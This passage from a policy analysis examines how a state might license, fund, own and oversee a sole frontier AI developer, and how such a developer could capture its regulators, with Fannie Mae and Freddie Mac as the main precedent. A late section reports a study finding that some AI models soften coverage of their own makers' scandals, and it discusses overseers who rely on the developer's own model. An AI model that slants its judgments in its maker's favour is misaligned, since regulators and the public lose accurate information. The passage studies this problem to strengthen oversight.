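MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But five years is a long time if AI is rapidly improving itself. The United States kept its word on Intelsat while it still needed other countries to build ground stations and carry traffic. A government with sole control of AGI might need them much less. Holding the review before the project reached AGI would be safer, because every member would still have something to offer.

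Lawmakers can also entrench a purpose and leave the technical details to rules that are easier to change. OpenAI's mission-only rule works this way. It has no computing threshold to go out of date, and it applies even to models that work in ways nobody had thought of in 2025. But the rule is vague, so directors who release a risky model can nearly always claim that the release serves humanity, and a court will hesitate to overrule them.

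A state can reduce that vagueness by pairing the purpose with a few fixed procedures. The developer might have to write down why a release is safe, show the reasons to an inspector before the release, and keep the records for a court. These procedures don't depend on how the model works. The regulator could then revise the specific tests as often as necessary, within the purpose the legislature set.

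Compensation terms need similar care. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants, then reversed the decision a few months later after the Fukushima disaster and eventually agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. If a sole AI developer had a right to compensation for every new rule, officials might delay an urgent safety order because of the cost. The contract could instead require the state to pay for unrecovered investment when it ends the arrangement for political or budgetary reasons, but not when it acts on a danger that an independent body has confirmed.

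## Public money and ownership stakes

A state that funds a developer can influence it without licensing it or holding a seat on its board. The form of funding mostly determines how much influence the state gains and who loses the money if the project fails.

### Seven forms of payment

| Form | Who bears the losses | Who gains from success | The state's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The public, up to the size of the grant; investors bear the rest | Investors | Conditions on each installment, and little after the last |
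| Fixed-price purchase | The company, if its costs exceed the price | The company | Control over what it buys |
| Cost-plus contract | The state, which pays the overruns | The company, through an agreed fee | Audits and detailed direction of the work |
| Regulated prices | Mostly customers | Customers, if the regulator passes savings on | Approval of prices and large investments |
| Loan guarantee | The state, if the company defaults | Shareholders | Loan conditions, strongest when default is near |
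| Non-voting shares | All shareholders, including the state | All shareholders, including the state | None formally |
| Voting shares | All shareholders, including the state | All shareholders, including the state | Votes and often directors |

A fixed price works best for a product the company knows how to make. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on a fixed-price contract for the KC-46, a military tanker derived from one of its own airliners. An AI developer would take a bigger risk on a model nobody has built yet. It would either demand a very high price or save money where the customer is unlikely to notice, such as on safety testing.

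Under a cost-plus contract, the state pays for testing, so the developer has no reason to skimp on it. DuPont built the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, but most companies want a larger fee. If the fee were a percentage of costs, a company could earn more by spending more, so American law forbids federal agencies to set fees that way. A fixed fee removes the reason to inflate costs but gives the company little reason to cut them.

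Under a loan guarantee, the state repays the lenders if the company can't. The solar manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 with a $535 million federal guarantee, and taxpayers lost most of that sum. Tesla repaid a $465 million federal loan early, in 2013, and the gains from its later growth went to its shareholders. If the government had held shares, the public would have received part of those gains.

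### Rate-of-return regulation

Some people expect AI companies to become something like utilities. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, a column for Reuters, asks whether they might eventually be seen as state-run ones. Privately owned utilities in the United States have usually had a regulator that limits their total revenue:

allowed revenue = operating cost + (allowed return × capital base)

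Suppose a sole developer has operating costs of $40 billion a year, including the value its chips lose as they age, and owns $100 billion of data centers and other capital. If the regulator allows a return of 10 percent, the developer can collect $40 billion + (0.10 × $100 billion) = $50 billion a year from its customers.

If investors would supply the capital for 7 percent, they need only $7 billion of the $10 billion return, and the developer keeps the other $3 billion as extra profit. Another $10 billion of data centers would raise its allowed return by $1 billion a year and its capital costs by $0.7 billion, so its annual profit would rise by $0.3 billion even if nobody needed the data centers. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive to overbuild in 1962. Economists who looked for it at American electric utilities in the 1970s got mixed results.

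The same incentive discourages efficiency. If the developer's researchers found a way to train an equally good model with $10 billion less equipment, the company would lose $0.3 billion a year by adopting the method. A regulator can refuse to count unnecessary equipment in the capital base, but it would have to know how many chips a frontier model needs, and the sole developer would be its main source of information. The regulator could also set the return closer to 7 percent, but if it misjudged and allowed only 6 percent, the developer would lose $0.1 billion a year on each extra $10 billion and would build too little.

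Rate-of-return regulation would be a large advantage to a state that wants a developer able to pause, because the developer could keep earning its $10 billion while its data centers sat idle. An ordinary company earns nothing from a model it holds back. The earnings would continue only if the regulator still counted the idle data centers in the capital base and customers kept paying. American regulators have often excluded idle power plants from the capital base, so the license would need to state explicitly that data centers idled by a safety pause still count.

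A price cap, like the one in British Telecom's license, lets the company keep any savings until the next review. An AI developer under such a cap would profit from using cheaper training methods, but also from testing its models less. The regulator could exempt safety spending from the cap and let customers pay for it separately, but the developer would then have a reason to describe as much of its spending as possible as safety work.

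### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai said state-owned firms under socialism had a "soft budget constraint" because those that lost money could expect a subsidy, a tax break, easy credit or permission to raise their prices. Kornai and Ágnes Matits later found that redistribution by the Hungarian state left little connection between what firms earned and what they kept. Managers therefore gained more from persuading officials than from controlling costs.

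A firm's budget can be soft without any promise of a rescue, as long as the firm expects one. Suppose a project has a 40 percent chance of making a developer $100 billion and a 60 percent chance of losing it $100 billion. The expected result is a loss of $20 billion (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100), so the developer should refuse. If it expects the state to cover $70 billion of any loss, its own expected result becomes a gain of $22 billion (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30). It then goes ahead, and the state's expected loss is $42 billion (0.6 × 70).

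Lenders also expect the government to cover the developer's debts if it fails, as they did with the implied guarantee of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so they accept lower interest rates. The developer can then borrow more and take bigger risks.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" or guarantee could help finance the company's chips. OpenAI had agreed to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. Friar withdrew the word "backstop" that night. The next day David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

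Altman acknowledged discussing guarantees for American chip factories. In October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, and to offer grants and loan guarantees to the industry's suppliers. So the company wanted public money in its supply chain, which would have lowered its own costs, but it denied wanting the state to guarantee its debts.

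Sacks argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. That argument would no longer hold if there were only one developer. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* already describes AI companies as too strategically important to fail. That description would fit a sole developer running hospital and military systems much better than it fits any of today's major companies.

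A state can make a rescue less attractive to the people who take the risks. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the government kept its factories running but let its shareholders lose their whole investment. Taxpayers still lost about $11 billion. A developer's license could likewise require that, in a rescue, shareholders lose their shares, lenders take losses and the state or a reserve company takes over the data centers and model weights. Investors would then have more reason to watch the developer closely.

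### The Intel and MP Materials stakes

Since January 2025, federal agencies have committed $30.8 billion to 49 deals that involve shares or something similar, according to Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security Officer* (2026). In one deal, nine quantum-computing companies are to give the government shares for $2.013 billion in grants.

The most prominent deal is with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, the government received 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. Most of the $8.9 billion it paid came from grants already awarded to Intel under the 2022 CHIPS Act. The news site SAN reports that the government can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The government has no board seat and promised to vote as Intel's board recommends.

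Intel had little choice. The Los Angeles Times article *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) draws on newly unsealed filings from a shareholder lawsuit. On August 18, the Commerce Department's Dave Shapiro told Intel's chief financial officer not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. According to the board's minutes, he added that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Intel and the department maintain that the deal was legal.

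The stake was worth $27.1 billion on December 1, 2026, about three times its original price, with shares at $62.54. It had been worth $61.7 billion on June 30, so it lost more than half its value in five months. A public service that relied on this money would have found it very hard to plan.

In the deal that made it Intel's largest shareholder, the government gave up its rights under an earlier $2.2 billion grant to share in Intel's profits and to reclaim money if Intel broke its commitments. It may therefore have had less formal influence over Intel as a shareholder than as a grant-maker.

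The government's shares in Intel were passive only in that it did not vote them independently. Informally, it did a good deal for the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed the heads of Nvidia, SpaceX and Apple to give Intel business, according to a New York Times report cited by Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, in a July 2026 column for the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad. All three companies now work with Intel. They may have had commercial reasons, but few chief executives would ignore such a request from the official who controls their export licenses.

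Under a July 2025 deal, the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths. The Pentagon can convert this stock into ordinary shares, and it has a ten-year right to buy more ordinary shares at a set price. Together these gave it an effective stake of about 15 percent and made it the largest shareholder. It also promised a loan, agreed to buy all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years, and guaranteed a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the company's main product. If the market price is lower, the Pentagon pays the difference.

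The Pentagon owns part of MP Materials, lends to it, buys from it and guarantees its prices. This support lets the company invest with little fear of Chinese competitors, which had driven down prices. But the Pentagon's shares gain value when its own payments raise the company's profits, so that gain is a poor measure of whether the support was good value.

In July 2026, Lutnick sought 51 percent of Pure Lithium, a battery startup, in return for arranging the financing of a factory. The company offered 9.9 percent and turned the deal down when the department insisted on 51, according to Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*, which relies on a Reuters report. Pure Lithium could refuse because it had other potential partners, whereas a developer that needed an exclusive license would have no alternative to the government.

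### OpenAI's 5 percent and Trump's passive stake

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that AI companies might give "pieces" to the American public, which would become their partner (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, describes his idea as voluntary and passive, with no votes or board seats. In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Altman wanted all the major American AI developers to contribute the same share to a public fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money.

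The table shows what such stakes would be worth. The last column is based on a population of 340 million Americans. The higher figure for OpenAI is the valuation at which it was seeking new investment in September, according to Bloomberg.

| Company and valuation | 5 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent, per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $852 billion (March 2026) | $42.6 billion | $426 billion | $125 |
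| OpenAI at $1.4 trillion (sought in September 2026) | $70 billion | $700 billion | $206 |
| Anthropic at $965 billion (June 2026) | $48.3 billion | $483 billion | $142 |

These are one-time values. If a fund paid out 5 percent of its holdings each year, OpenAI's gift would give each American between $6 and $10 a year. The valuations also change quickly. Foley & Lardner's *The Growth Equity Docket Vol. 1 No. 12* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $110.76, up 50 percent from a low of $73.85 eight days earlier.

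OpenAI might get back more than it gave if it gave the federal government a stake worth $42.6 billion. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, in the Hindustan Times, notes that the company plans to spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, and suggests that a federal stake could serve as an implicit backstop and lower its borrowing costs. If OpenAI borrowed half of that sum and the stake cut its interest rate by two percentage points, it would save $6 billion a year and recover the value of the gift in about seven years. The size of any such cut is a guess, but lenders would surely notice that the government had a reason to keep the company from failing.

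Neither idea has produced a publicly known agreement. According to Latitude Media, Anthropic stayed out of the equity talks. The other developers had made no public commitment by July, when the Financial Times called OpenAI's talks conceptual and early-stage. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* argues that Congress would first have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and set rules for selling them and spending the proceeds. Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but that order alone could not supply those powers.

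### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) would give the public a compulsory ownership stake in the AI industry. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations, so Google would have to split off its AI business.

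The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each company it covers to pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. The government would get half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. If a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

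This last rule, which keeps the fund's stake at half of the company, would make it very expensive to raise money by selling shares, because the fund would also own half of whatever new investors put in. If a developer sold $100 billion of new shares, about $50 billion would go to the fund. New investors would pay a lower price to allow for this, so the existing private shareholders would bear the cost. Developers would probably borrow instead, and a company with more debt is more likely to need a rescue.

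*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Those payments would total about $350 billion a year, or 5 percent of the fund's starting value. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make them. If all the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, because the fund would receive only half, and they could not spend that money on data centers or safety research.

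The office also claims that AI companies, not the government, would bear any loss in the companies' value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if the companies lost half their value, the fund would shrink to $3.5 trillion and the yearly payment to around $500.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. The bill gives these directors five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It protects them from lawsuits when they put these goals before profit, which would resolve the conflict of duties that a state-appointed director normally has under Delaware law. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority. It could probably also pass most of its own proposals, because many small shareholders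 never vote.

The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Sanders introduced the bill eleven days before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. That ruling might not cover the commission, which would manage shares rather than enforce rules. If the ruling did apply, a president could dismiss commissioners over how they voted the shares of any large AI company. The lists would then be the main protection, because they would limit whom he could appoint as replacements.

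The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). The bill had not received a hearing when SAN reported on it in July, and no later progress is known. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though Sanders can introduce it again. Trump said in June that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics, but he was describing a voluntary plan without votes.

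### Owner, customer and regulator

A state that owns part of its only developer would also buy from it and regulate it. The state should want low prices as a customer but high prices as an owner. If it owns half of the company, it gets back up to 50 cents of each dollar it overpays, so its officials have less reason to bargain hard. As a regulator, it may have to issue orders that reduce the value of its own shares.

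Latitude Media applies this concern to electricity. Federal officials are writing rules on how quickly data centers can connect to the grid and how much of the cost they must pay. A government that owned AI companies would profit if they connected quickly and other electricity users paid more of the cost. Passive shares would create the same conflict of interest, because the government already has the power to write the rules.

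A government has a financial interest in a company's profits even when it owns no shares, because it taxes them. Suppose a safety order costs an American developer $10 billion in profit. At a 21 percent corporate tax rate, the Treasury loses $2.1 billion. Shareholders lose the remaining $7.9 billion, so a 5 percent stake would cost the government about $0.4 billion more, and a 50 percent stake almost $4 billion more. By this measure, OpenAI's proposed gift would make the existing conflict of interest only slightly worse, while the Sanders bill would nearly triple the government's loss.

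Tax revenue comes from the whole economy, so if one of several competing developers loses $10 billion to a rival, the Treasury collects much the same amount as before. A government that owned shares only in the losing developer would lose money, which gives it a reason to favor that developer. Mallaby worries that if only some companies donated shares, the government would favor them, and he would tax AI companies instead of taking stakes in them. Taxation would lose part of this advantage if there were only one developer, because no domestic rival could make up the lost tax.

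American Action Forum also warns that if the government held stakes in many companies, directors at competing developers would all represent the same owner, which might prefer that they compete less. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, but it would be hard to prove why directors at two companies had both voted to raise prices. A state with only one developer would not have this problem, because it has already given up competition between developers.

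### Separate funds, silent shares and taxes

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. A stake can do one without the other. A nonvoting 5 percent stake would redistribute a little money but provide no oversight, while a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel provides oversight but redistributes little or no money. The Sanders bill is meant to do both, so the same commission would have to consider both public safety and the value of a $7 trillion fund.

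The separate fund that Kalash proposes would keep its managers apart from regulators, so the managers could not easily ask a regulator to protect their investment. In 2009, officials similarly placed the government's nearly 80 percent stake in the insurer AIG in a trust with three independent trustees. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, objects that the Intel deal has no such protection against conflicts of interest, and that Congress had no part in it. A separate fund does less to restrain a president, who can reward or punish the company through other departments, as Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf suggest.

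Omarova (2026) distinguishes three kinds of institution that invest public money: sovereign wealth funds (Norway), national development banks (Germany) and state holding companies (Singapore). Norway's fund is worth over $2 trillion and may not invest in Norwegian companies, which keeps the state from regulating what the fund owns. It also spreads its risk over thousands of foreign companies. A fund built around one national AI developer could neither separate ownership from regulation in this way nor spread its risk. It would be closer to Singapore's state holding company, which owns large stakes in important domestic businesses.

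Critics doubt that any of these designs would work. The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that even a minority stake becomes a means of control when politicians influence business decisions, and that state ownership of important technology companies "reliably" leads to stagnation and cronyism. The first claim fits Intel reasonably well, but the second is too strong. Taiwan's government provided almost half of TSMC's original capital in 1987 and still owns about 6 percent of the company, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

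Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, objects that Washington has no plan for selling its current stakes, whereas it did for those it took in past bailouts. A fixed date for selling would limit how long officials could use the shares as leverage. But if the state sold its shares in a sole developer, the public would give up its part of any later monopoly profits, and the state would need a tax or regulated prices to recover them.

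The Sanders bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. That protects the fund's assets, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money, and no statute can stop a later Congress from doing so. The developer's license rule on shareholder losses would probably work better, because it would keep the service running and still make investors take the losses.

The state could also take a claim that does not grow with the company's success, such as a fixed-rate loan. A lender may lose its money if a gamble fails but, unlike a shareholder, earns no more if the gamble multiplies the company's value. A state that lent to its developer would therefore have a financial reason to prefer caution. The public would miss out on the largest profits unless the state taxed them.

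## How the developer can gain control over its overseers

A developer that relies on the state for its license, its funding or its biggest contract has a lot to gain from influencing the officials who decide on them. Research on regulatory capture mostly concerns railroads, utilities and banks, but its reasoning applies to any company with one powerful overseer.

### Why officials side with a company

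In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company wants subsidies and a ban on competitors, and politicians want votes and money. The company tends to win because it gains a great deal from a favorable rule while each member of the public loses very little. Suppose a rule lets a sole AI developer overcharge by $3.4 billion a year. Each of 340 million Americans would lose $10 a year, which few would bother to fight over, but the developer could spend $100 million a year defending the rule and still keep $3.3 billion.

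*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency for information. The agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Suppose an inspector finds a flaw that would cost the developer $100 million to fix, and legislators have no other way to learn of it. Her silence is worth $100 million to the company. The company can't simply pay her, and indirect rewards such as a later job are worth less to her than they cost the company. If each dollar it spends is worth ten cents to her, it could still offer her favors worth up to $10 million to her.

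The legislature can reward her more for reporting the flaw or make her silence less valuable to the developer. If the license let the developer recover 90 percent of the cost of safety repairs from its customers, her silence would save it only $10 million, and the most it could offer her would fall to $1 million. But the developer would then have less reason to keep repair costs down.

Capture is easy to allege because nearly every rule benefits somebody. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss, Daniel Carpenter sets a demanding standard of proof, under which the accuser must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter's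 warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still helps the public but less than it should, from strong capture, which alone justifies abolishing the regulator because the public would be better off with no regulation.

### Studies of AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, or steering which questions officials consider, came up as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and managing information in 9. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none,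 and only three interviews touched on companies using rules against competitors.

An exclusive license would make that last danger much more important. One expert had dismissed it because AI companies had not yet commercialized their products successfully, which is no longer true. The counts also call for some caution, because the interviewer showed experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered. They show which channels experts recognized, but not how much any channel changed policy.

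*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for 27 patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation," followed by violations and disputed readings of existing law. Most of these cases would not meet Carpenter's standard. When a company makes an argument in a newspaper, it is trying to influence policy, but the article doesn't show that it succeeded. The argument may also be correct, since regulation does sometimes stifle innovation.

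### Lobbying and elections

AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In the third quarter, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted about $7.5 million, up 61 percent on a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any of the three.

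These sums are tiny for companies worth around a trillion dollars, and the companies want more than light regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), says they have lobbied as much to win government support for the industry as to deter rules. A sole developer would have both aims, since the same officials might fund and regulate it.

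Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, which favors light federal regulation, has received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

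The results in the 2026 midterms were mixed. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives an early count in which 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of 17 for its rival, but many of the 41 were in safe seats. In a New York primary, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, but he lost to a candidate who received about $8 million in help from the other side. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Brockman withdrew a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

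Companies can benefit from political spending even if their allies lose elections, because blocking a law in Congress is much easier than passing one. But in 2026, AI money went to both sides. A sole developer would have no AI company spending against it, and its opponents would need to raise money from people with less at stake.

### Jobs, information and expertise

An official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to offend it. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would benefit it. The experts disagreed about how much such moves from government to industry have mattered in AI so far.

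Evidence from finance suggests that the prospect of a private job can even make regulators tougher. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that government securities lawyers who later joined law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to advertise their skill. Being tough makes sense when many firms are hiring. An AI inspector who upset OpenAI today could still apply to Google. If there were only one frontier developer, an inspector who upset it would risk losing her only chance at a private job that used her specialty.

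A company can also influence officials by choosing what they learn. Law professors have worried that businesses bury agencies in technical material. Tran and colleagues tested this with 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Businesses therefore did not seem to gain influence by citing more evidence. But when they cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities.

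The study left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put most of its technical material, and could not cover private briefings. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave some of the legal work to them.

Officials who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in AI these are often dominant companies with their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former officials, then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, offered real expertise "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals." A legislator with no other source of expertise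 could not have told the two apart.

The developer also gains influence when the state uses its product. A ministry that runs its benefits system on the developer's model will lobby within the government against suspending the model.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The best-measured parallel is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies. Congress chartered Fannie in 1938 and Freddie in 1970 to keep mortgage credit available (Congressional Budget Office [CBO], 2025). They bought mortgages from lenders, pooled them and sold the pools to investors with a guarantee against most losses from default. Fannie had private shareholders from 1968 and Freddie from 1989.

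The charters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac exempted the companies from state and local income taxes and their securities from federal registration. The president appointed five of the eighteen directors on each board to one-year terms. The Treasury could lend each company $2.25 billion, which was about 0.2 percent of Fannie's assets in 2003. Officials denied that the government guaranteed the companies' debts, but investors took these ties as a sign that the government would pay them if necessary.

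*Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* (Lucas and Torregrosa, 2004), written for CBO, estimated that this belief cut interest rates by 0.41 percentage points on the companies' debt and 0.30 points on their mortgage-backed securities. The companies passed on about 0.25 points to home buyers, or $500 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. The table shows the value of the subsidy on each year's new securities, together with that year's tax and regulatory exemptions.

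| Year | Subsidy to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Kept by the companies and their shareholders | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10.7 billion | $3.9 billion | 36% |
| 2001 | $18.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 35% |
| 2002 | $18.3 billion | $6.5 billion | 36% |
| 2003 | $19.6 billion | $6.2 billion | 32% |

The 2003 figures are slightly low because Freddie Mac had not published its accounts. Nader's *Fannie Mae/Freddie Mac* reports that a 1996 CBO study put the subsidy at $6.5 billion and the share the companies kept at about a third. Wayne Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist whose work Lucas and Torregrosa discuss, estimated that the companies passed on only 0.07 percentage points, or $140 a year on the same mortgage. The share is therefore uncertain, but by both estimates the companies kept a large part of a subsidy meant for home buyers.

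Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept more of the subsidy on mortgages they held than on those they only guaranteed, and they shifted toward holding mortgages. Between 1990 and 2003, the mortgages Freddie Mac held rose from 6 to 43 percent of its outstanding debt and securities, and Fannie Mae's rose from 28 to 40 percent. Holtz-Eakin (2005), then CBO's director, told senators that the mortgage market did not need these large holdings and that both companies lagged behind the market in serving low-income borrowers.

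Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a weak regulator. Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight in 1992 and voted on its budget every year, whereas bank regulators set their own fees. The law required the companies to hold only 45 cents of capital for every $100 of mortgages they guaranteed, so a loss of half a percent would have wiped it out. The office finished a stricter rule in 2001, about seven years past its deadline.

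The directors appointed by the president did not prevent lobbying or misconduct at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The companies spent around $170 million on federal lobbying in the decade before 2008. In 2005 Freddie Mac secretly paid consultants $2 million to campaign against a Senate bill that would have strengthened the companies' regulator, and the bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. In 2006 Freddie Mac paid a $3.8 million penalty over illegal fundraising, which was then the largest penalty in the Federal Election Commission's history. The regulator reported the same year that Fannie Mae's executives had manipulated earnings to obtain bonuses. They had also used lobbyists to seek an investigation of the regulator and a cut in its budget until its director was replaced.

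This is a strong case by Carpenter's standard, because policy drifted from a stated public purpose, the companies profited, and there is direct evidence of their intent. Causation is harder to prove, because Congress might have kept the regulator weak without any lobbying. Many members wanted cheap mortgages for their voters and liked a subsidy that did not appear in the budget.

In July 2008, with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in trouble, CBO estimated that a proposed rescue power would have an expected cost of $25 billion, allowing for the chance that the Treasury would never use it. In September the government took control of the companies, which by then guaranteed more than half of the country's outstanding mortgages, according to CBO's *The Budgetary Impact of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*. The Treasury paid in $95.6 billion in the 2009 fiscal year, and CBO put that year's full subsidy cost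 at $291 billion. The companies have since paid the Treasury more in dividends than it put in, but taxpayers carried the risk for years without charging for it.

### What carries over to an AI developer

Like Fannie Mae, a sole AI developer could borrow cheaply because lenders expected a government rescue that nobody had promised, and it could spend part of the savings on defending its position. It would also be politically hard to criticize. Critics of Fannie Mae risked seeming opposed to home ownership, and those who criticized a national AI developer would risk seeming sympathetic to China. Fannie Mae's lobbyists could threaten its regulator's budget every year. A legislature could prevent this by funding the AI regulator through a fixed levy on the developer.

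Other parts of the story don't apply to an AI developer. The government could take over both companies in a weekend because their main asset was the government's own credit and their staff went on guaranteeing mortgages, but an AI developer's researchers could leave after a takeover. The Treasury could also repair the damage with money, which might not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

CBO could measure the subsidy by comparing the companies' borrowing costs with those of similarly rated financial firms, and the mortgages they bought with larger ones they were not allowed to buy. If only one company trained frontier models, economists would have little to compare it with. They would find it hard to judge what its models should cost or how well they should perform, so even serious capture might go unmeasured.

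### When the developer's model does the overseer's work

Officials may use the developer's own AI to summarize incident reports, draft rules or test new models. The developer could then influence this work through how it trains the AI, whereas an ordinary company can only lobby the people who do the work.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models favor their makers. The study asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of prompt. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers' controversies than on other companies'. The study found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favoritism.

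The experiment does not show that developers intended this, and discussing the news is a different task from checking a safety report. But Finke and Casper note that nobody could detect the bias in normal use, because it appears only in a fairly large statistical test. A regulator who read a few dozen summaries would probably miss it. The test also required models from several companies. With models from only one company, the researchers could not have told whether the answers were biased or that company's scandals were milder.

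Copies of a model also share blind spots. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports of serious incidents, and each human reviewer overlooks 10 percent of them, independently of the others. If two reviewers read every report, both would miss about one (0.1 × 0.1 × 100). If the reviewers were instead copies of one model that always overlooks the same 10 percent, they would miss ten, however many copies the regulator used.

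Tran and colleagues' study shows that such help is useful and can be checked. They used Google's Gemini to extract citations from the comments and Anthropic's Claude to classify the difficult ones, although AI companies are among the interests that try to shape these rules. They checked 623 of Claude's classifications by hand and found 620 correct. An agency could check a random sample of its model's work in the same way, as long as it kept enough staff who could do the job without the model.

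### Expertise, evaluators and political money

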